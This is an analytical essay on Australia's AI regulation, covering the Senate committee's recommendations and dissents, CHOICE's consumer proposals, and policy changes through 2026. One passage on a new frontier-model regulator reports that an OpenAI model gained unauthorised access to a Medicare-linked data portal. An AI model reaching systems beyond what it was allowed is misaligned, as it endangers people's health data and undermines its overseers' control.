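Recommendation 4 is modest in scope. The committee advised the government to concentrate on specialised models and on applications that use other companies' general-purpose models. Some witnesses wanted Australia to build its own large language model. The Australian Senate's *Developing the AI industry in Australia* cites an estimate of A$563 million for servers on the scale that OpenAI was believed to have used for recent ChatGPT models, and perhaps A$1 billion with other costs. Adapting an existing model might cost A$100 million. If Australia followed the committee's advice, the cost of Recommendation 3 would fall mainly on foreign developers.

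Recommendations 11 and 12 came from a review of the Privacy Act and the royal commission into Robodebt, an automated scheme that unlawfully pursued welfare recipients for debts. The government had already agreed to both sets of proposals, so the committee was asking it to carry them out.

### The case against a new Act

Chapter 2 of the Australian Senate report quotes several witnesses who thought Australia might not need an AI Act. SBS, a public broadcaster, argued that the country already had relevant rules and that a separate law could add duplication and "unnecessary layers of regulation". The Financial Services Council worried about red tape in industries that already had their own rules for the same risks. The Governance Institute of Australia wanted the government to review how well existing laws dealt with AI. DIGI, which represents digital companies, wanted the government to clarify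 and strengthen those laws before passing new ones.

This is a serious argument. A bank that uses AI to assess loans must already obey laws on credit, privacy and discrimination, and it answers to regulators that know the industry. An AI Act could add another risk assessment and another regulator for the same loan. Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, told the committee that discrimination law already covers new technology and that its general principles don't change. She wanted Australia to use and adapt its existing laws, then write specific rules for any problems created by AI that those laws could not handle. If the government legislates before it has found those problems, it may impose costs on businesses without giving anyone more protection.

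Existing regulators could also issue guidance on AI fairly quickly. The Actuaries Institute asked the government to have them do so, according to *Automated decision-making*, chapter 5 of the Australian Senate's report.

The committee wrote that the arguments for adapting existing laws came particularly from big technology companies that develop general-purpose AI. This poorly describes the witnesses it quoted, who included SBS, the Governance Institute and the Human Rights Commission, none of which develops AI. The Human Rights Commission also wanted a national AI Commissioner to help organisations reduce bias.

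The department gave the better reply in its proposals paper. Many existing laws assume that a human makes each decision, so it is unclear who is responsible when software makes one. People may also struggle to get redress if they cannot find out how a system works. The ARC Centre of Excellence on Automated Decision-Making and Society said, for example, that the guarantees in consumer law would probably apply to a company that sells an AI app but not to the developer of the underlying model. These are real gaps, but Parliament could fill many of them by amending existing laws. The committee relied on its argument about fragmentation to show that an AI Act would be better.

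The committee admitted that an AI Act "could potentially introduce undesirable duplication" and said the government should try to minimise this. It judged the benefits to outweigh the risk, but did not estimate the costs or explain how to reduce them. The department's idea was to let equally protective laws take precedence, so the bank could avoid a second assessment if credit law already required a good enough one.

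### The dissent and the additional comments

In their *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds wrote that they did "not necessarily oppose" an AI Act, but wanted one only as a last resort, to fill gaps that the government could not fill by amending existing laws. They believed that an Act would inevitably reduce private-sector productivity at a time when Australia's productivity was barely growing. They cited a forecast that AI could add up to A$115 billion a year to the economy, but gave no estimate of how much of this an AI Act would put at risk.

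The two senators also accused the government of "complete inaction", even though it had acknowledged in January that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm from AI. Both criticisms make sense if the government can amend those laws quickly. But reviewing and amending laws on privacy, consumer protection, companies and many other areas could take years, and a last-resort test would delay an AI Act until that work was done.

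McGrath and Reynolds thought that sufficiently robust principles for defining high-risk AI would make a list unnecessary. They overlooked the committee's main reason for a list, which was to give businesses more certainty. They opposed Recommendation 5 because they did not think that every use of AI by "people at work" was high-risk, but the recommendation covered only AI that affects people's rights at work. They supported several other recommendations, including extending work health and safety law to genuine risks from AI.

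The Australian Greens thought the report did too little. Shoebridge wrote that its focus on high-risk AI had left more mainstream uses without adequate consideration. CHOICE had made a similar complaint in January about the government's plans. Shoebridge asked for a national AI strategy but did not propose specific rules for medium-risk uses. He also wanted to let computers make decisions without human involvement only if the people affected would be better off.

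Pocock (2024), in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, supported all 13 recommendations but wanted faster action. He asked for legislation on the guardrails in the next sitting period and for a national AI safety centre in the next budget. The Australian Government (2026) did not table its response until 1 April 2026.

### How the recommendations compare with CHOICE's requests

| CHOICE's request | The committee's recommendation |
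|---|---|
| An AI Act under Option 3 | The same (Recommendation 1) |
| Principles to define high-risk AI | Principles with an open list of examples (Recommendation 2) |
| All general-purpose AI to count as high-risk | The same, for models (Recommendation 3) |
| A list of banned uses, including facial recognition | None |
| An AI Commissioner | None by name, though Option 3 includes an independent regulator |
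| A digital ombudsman | None |
| An unfair trading prohibition and a general safety provision | None |
| A fair and reasonable test in privacy law | None; Recommendation 11 covers only automated decisions |
| Action on personalised pricing | None |

The committee had heard from several groups about banning some uses of AI. The Law Council listed five practices that the EU AI Act prohibits, including social scoring and compiling facial recognition databases, and the committee itself described such uses as "improper and inappropriate". Digital Rights Watch supported European-style prohibitions. The Victorian Trades Hall Council wanted to stop employers using AI to hire, fire, discipline or promote workers. The committee did not explain why it recommended no bans. It may have followed the proposals paper, which proposed none.

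In its interim report, the committee had asked the government to review possible responses to political deepfakes, including bans during election periods. Pocock wanted to ban the use of AI in electoral material before the next federal election.

The committee was closer to CHOICE on enforcement than it may appear from the table. The government could not fully adopt Option 3 without appointing an independent regulator to enforce the Act. But the committee did not say whether this should be a new body or what powers it should have. Chapter 5 of the Senate report includes a detailed proposal from Digital Rights Watch for a regulator that could impose fines, prohibit unsafe systems and order companies to retrain their algorithms. The committee noted that other witnesses preferred to rely on existing laws and regulators, and it did not choose between the two approaches. The monitoring body in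 Recommendation 12 would deal only with government decisions.

The committee also made no recommendation about who should check AI systems before release. In evidence to the committee, the advocacy group Good Ancestors Policy cited a University of Queensland survey in which mandatory audits before release were the public's second most popular priority for AI. This result supports CHOICE's own survey.

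The committee added no bans to the guardrails, so a shop could probably keep scanning every customer's face and a dating app could keep charging older users more. Recommendation 11 would let people ask how a company made an automated decision, but only if the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect on them, which a higher subscription price probably would not have.

CHOICE and the committee agree on some points, but this does not show that CHOICE influenced the result. CHOICE made no submission in its own name, and chapters 1, 2, 3 and 5 of the report do not mention it. The Human Rights Law Centre and the Regional Universities Network had both told the committee they favoured a law like the EU's, and Option 3 came from the department.

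CHOICE may still have had some indirect influence. The committee quoted the government's summary of its 2023 consultation, which noted that "consumers and academic groups" were more likely than industry to want new laws or an AI Act. That summary drew on 510 submissions, including CHOICE's. CHOICE also commented on the 2024 proposals paper. The committee knew of some responses to that paper, but the only supporters it named were the Law Council and the Tech Council.

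## What happened to the proposals, 2025 to December 2026

The government decided against the AI Act that CHOICE and the Senate committee wanted. Its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 relies instead on existing laws, voluntary guidance and targeted amendments. During 2026 the government partly changed its position, promising binding rules for data centres and a regulator for the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Neither promise covers shops that scan faces or apps that charge older users more.

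### Why there is no AI Act

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, had argued against new AI laws in an interim report in August 2025. It recommended pausing work on the mandatory guardrails until reviews of existing laws had shown what gaps remained. It saw AI-specific rules as a last resort, much as McGrath and Reynolds had in their dissent.

The Australian Government took 16 months to answer the Senate committee. It tabled its response in April 2026, grouping the recommendations by subject without saying which ones it accepted. It dealt with the requests for an AI Act, a definition of high-risk AI and special treatment of general-purpose models under one heading, along with several others. It agreed that "a comprehensive regulatory approach is essential", but said that established laws would "remain the foundation", including those on privacy, online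 safety, consumer protection, discrimination and work.

The government's main reason was that these laws already address many of the risks, and that it could update them as the technology changed. This is a reasonable case for amending them first. But the government did not answer the committee's argument that reforming laws one at a time would protect people in some areas but not others. It also did not discuss a problem its own industry department raised in 2024, that many existing laws cover businesses that use AI but not its developers.

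The government set up an AI Safety Institute, with A$29.8 million over four years, to help find gaps. The institute tests advanced models and advises ministers and regulators. It is not a regulator, so it relies on others to act on what it finds.

By 2026 it was also much harder to argue, as the committee had in 2024, that an Australian Act would fit with what Canada, the US and the EU were doing. Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025 when its Parliament was prorogued, and President Trump revoked the US order on AI the same month. The EU kept its AI Act but postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

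### The change of course in July 2026

On 15 July 2026 the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory "Australian Standards for AI", with legislation to follow in early 2027. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called this a significant change of policy. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) described it as a shift away from the National AI Plan.

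Most of the detail was about data centres, although the name suggests something close to an AI Act. Albanese said in *AI in Australia's interests* that operators of large new data centres would have to underwrite new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and put in at least as much energy as they took out. They would also have to limit their water use. He promised that the law would leave artists and journalists in control of their work, including its price, when companies wanted to train AI on it. These plans relate to the Senate committee's recommendations on infrastructure and the creative industries, not to its first three.

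Albanese said it was "not our goal to try and legislate for every possible eventuality or risk", because that could cost Australia investment. He wanted the government to be able to respond to problems as they arose. This is a good objection to a law that tries to list every dangerous use of AI, but it is weaker against CHOICE's proposal, which defined high-risk AI by principles and let the list of banned uses change so that the law could keep up.

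Albanese also conceded part of CHOICE's case, saying the government had responded to AI "issue-by-issue, sector by sector" and now needed a coordinated approach like those it had developed for civil aviation and genetics. In 2024, CHOICE had cited Australia's civil aviation and gene technology laws as precedents for an AI Act. But Albanese's coordinated approach consisted of the standards and an Office of AI in his department to design them.

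SBS reported that the Greens and the Coalition criticised the office for opposite reasons. Shoebridge, for the Greens, said it would have no statutory powers and would not give Australians the protections they wanted. Angus Taylor, the opposition leader, said it would add bureaucracy and hinder the use of AI. Shoebridge's criticism was the stronger one for consumers, because an office that coordinates policy cannot investigate a complaint or fine a company.

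*From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, August 2026) said the government was moving towards a more coordinated approach to AI but had ruled out a single economy-wide framework. Webb and colleagues noted that Albanese had not said who would have to follow the standards, and thought it would most likely be AI companies and data centre developers.

### A regulator for the most advanced models

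The government went further after a security breach. In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and in September the government commissioned a rapid review. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that on 10 November Albanese announced the government would legislate for safety and security standards and create a regulator to enforce them. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) linked the decision to wider concern about hacking incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies.

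The rules would apply to companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. These companies would have to:

- let independent evaluators examine their models
- assess risks and keep security controls in place throughout development and use
- disclose their safety and security frameworks
- report incidents to the government quickly.

White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, described the measures as the government's response to the Medicare incident, and they fit that purpose. They resemble several of the 2024 guardrails, and the regulator could impose significant penalties, as CHOICE had wanted its proposed AI Commissioner to do. The requirement for independent evaluation goes beyond CHOICE's nine recommendations of October 2024.

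But the plan leaves out the businesses that most consumers deal with, such as a bank that uses AI to refuse loans or a shop that buys facial recognition software, because they are not frontier developers. The announced duties also don't include the guardrails requiring that people be told when AI affects a decision about them and be able to challenge it. Even for frontier companies, some of the plan is tentative. Xinhua reported that Albanese had accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but one of them was only to consider compulsory reporting of misaligned behaviour and criminal penalties for the worst breaches.

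Later in November, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its final report. Parliament had set it up on 20 August at the Coalition's suggestion and with the government's support. The committee had just over three months to examine 13 areas and took submissions only until 14 September. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported that the committee made more than 40 recommendations, including an AI Safety Regulator, a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, and payment for creators whose work is used to train models. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reported that the committee also wanted computing capacity reserved for Australian use and conditions on companies that train advanced models in the country. The recommendations do not bind the government.

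### Changes to existing law

CHOICE had always wanted stronger consumer and privacy laws alongside an AI Act. With no Act coming, these laws became its main way to get new protections.

In October 2025 the Treasury finished its review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law. It concluded that the law was broadly suited to AI, though some parts could be clearer. In July 2026 six ministers used the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* to promise further work. The table shows where the main reforms stood then.

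| Reform | Purpose | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of automated decisions | Make organisations describe such decisions in their privacy policies | Law, starting on 10 December 2026 |
| Second round of privacy reform | Strengthen and simplify the rules on personal data | Promise to consult |
| Digital duty of care | Make AI companies build in safety and act on potential harm | Promise to legislate |
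| Consumer law on surveillance pricing and AI shopping agents | Still open | Promise to examine options |
| Rules for automated decisions by federal agencies | Make government decisions fair, accurate and transparent | Promise to develop a framework |
| General safety provision | Make businesses ensure that products are safe before sale | Not on the ministers' list |

The digital duty of care is the closest thing to the general safety provision that CHOICE had been requesting since 2023. Both would make companies prevent harm instead of waiting for complaints. But the government has described the duty mainly as a way to prevent online harms, while a general safety provision would cover all products, whether or not they use AI.

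The new disclosure rule applies when a computer program substantially makes a decision that affects a person's rights or interests. The organisation will have to say in its privacy policy what kinds of decisions it makes this way and what kinds of personal information it uses. This partly answers CHOICE's 2020 complaint that Tinder had not told customers their data might affect prices. It is debatable whether the price of a dating subscription affects someone's "rights or interests". Even if it does, the company would only have to disclose the practice in its privacy policy, which many customers never read.

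The Senate committee wanted something stronger, a right for people to ask how a computer had reached a decision about them. The Australian Government said in April that it was still considering this as part of its work on automated decisions in government services. It is odd to consider the proposal there, because it came from a review of the Privacy Act, which also covers private companies.

CHOICE had also asked for a test of whether a business's use of personal data is fair and reasonable. The ministers did not mention the test in July, but it could still be part of the second round of privacy reform.

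The prohibition on unfair trading seems to have made more progress. CHOICE's 2026 petition asks the government to extend "protections against unfair trading practices" under national competition and consumer law to financial services. This suggests the government had at least settled on protections for other businesses. CHOICE evidently did not expect them to solve personalised pricing, because it asked for a separate ban.

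### Bunnings and Kmart

CHOICE's complaint about facial recognition led to two rulings against retailers. In 2024 the Privacy Commissioner found that Bunnings had breached customers' privacy by scanning their faces. The system ran in 62 stores between 2018 and 2021 (Dino, 2026, *Privacy commissioner updates guidance on facial recognition technology in retail spaces*). In August 2025 the commissioner also ruled against Kmart.

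Bunnings published footage of people attacking its staff and appealed to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can reconsider regulators' decisions. The tribunal found the company was entitled to use facial recognition in certain circumstances. Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers’ faces across Australia* (2026) dates the decision to February 2026, while Dino gives March.

The privacy regulator then rewrote its guidance to reflect the decision and published it by early August. According to the guidance, the Privacy Act neither bans facial recognition nor expressly permits it. A shop normally needs each customer's valid consent, and a prominent sign is not usually enough to obtain it. A shop can scan faces without consent only if a narrow exception applies, and must then show that scanning is reasonably necessary and proportionate. It should first consider whether ordinary cameras,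 guards, staff training or closer work with police would be enough.

The guidance supports the arguments CHOICE made about faceprints, consent and less intrusive security in its complaint. But the outcome went against CHOICE, because the tribunal accepted that a retailer could sometimes justify scanning people without their consent.

On 1 December 2026 Bunnings announced that it would introduce facial recognition in most of its Australian stores. It will start in South Australia in February 2027 and in Victoria in mid-2027, and the other states and territories will follow. Bunnings said it would delete each customer's image and template within two seconds unless the face matched one on its watchlist of known offenders.

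To justify the plan, Bunnings reported 8,066 threatening, aggressive or violent events in its stores in 2025–26, which is a serious problem for its staff. But facial recognition can identify only people already on the watchlist, so the number of events involving repeat offenders would be more useful. Bunnings said repeat offenders were regularly responsible but did not give a number.

John Pane of Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, told Information Age that the stores' existing cameras did effectively the same thing, and that cameras help to investigate crimes but do not prevent them. This overlooks that facial recognition can warn staff as soon as a known offender walks in, though whether that prevents violence depends on how they respond. Pane also objected that the system treats every customer as a suspect. The two-second deletion does not resolve that objection, because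 Bunnings still scans everyone who enters.

The regulator said it had not endorsed or approved the rollout, and told other retailers to treat the tribunal's decision as a case study rather than a "green light". Its guidance also advises businesses with several premises to assess the risks at each one separately. A store with frequent assaults would have a much better case for scanning than one with hardly any, so Bunnings may struggle to justify the system in most of its stores.

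Kmart's challenge to the ruling against it is still before the tribunal, with hearings due in early 2027. Refund fraud was one of the reasons Kmart gave for scanning customers, so the case could help show whether a shop can scan everyone to prevent financial losses, or only if there is a threat to people's safety.

Public opinion has moved closer to CHOICE's position. In the regulator's 2026 survey, 45% of Australians named facial recognition as one of their biggest privacy risks, up from 27% in 2023.

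### Surveillance pricing and CHOICE's new campaign

Australia has made less progress on personalised pricing, which CHOICE and the government now often call surveillance pricing. In July the ministers promised only to "examine options", and they did not say they favoured a ban.

CHOICE did ask for one when it launched a campaign in October 2026. CHOICE's *Sign the petition for safe, fair and accountable AI* called on the government to pass "strong laws" to protect consumers, and listed six main changes:

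- ban businesses from using personal information to set individualised prices
- apply the proposed privacy reforms to businesses of every type and size
- bring AI chatbots, email services, search engines, online marketplaces and dating apps into the new Scams Prevention Framework
- give the ACCC more resources to tackle the misuse of AI
- give people fair and timely help when digital services go wrong
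- extend the unfair trading protections to financial services.

The pricing ban would address the Tinder case better than anything CHOICE proposed in 2024. CHOICE counts age, gender and location as personal information, so the ban would cover an app that charges people over 30 twice as much, whether the app sets prices with AI or a simple rule.

The ban is so broad that, taken literally, it could end pensioner discounts and stop car insurers from charging young drivers more. CHOICE's own examples include a supermarket that adjusts its specials to each customer's purchase history, which saves some shoppers money. A ban might also lead a dating app to raise its prices for younger users instead of lowering them for older ones. A workable law would need exemptions, and the petition does not propose any.

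CHOICE promoted a new survey during the campaign. *Not impressed* (Kollmorgen, 2026), a CHOICE article, reported that fewer than one in ten Australians say AI is improving products and services. Its web page was also titled "9 in 10 Australians think AI is not improving products and services", which is a stronger claim, because some of those who did not say AI is improving them may have been unsure. The finding suggests that few consumers are enthusiastic about AI, but it doesn't show what kind of law they want.

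The petition does not mention an AI Act or an AI Commissioner. CHOICE has not withdrawn its earlier request, and an AI Act would count as a strong law. But the government could make all six changes in the petition without one, mostly by amending existing laws and giving the ACCC more money. The six changes also do not include a ban on facial recognition, which CHOICE put on its list of prohibited uses in 2024.
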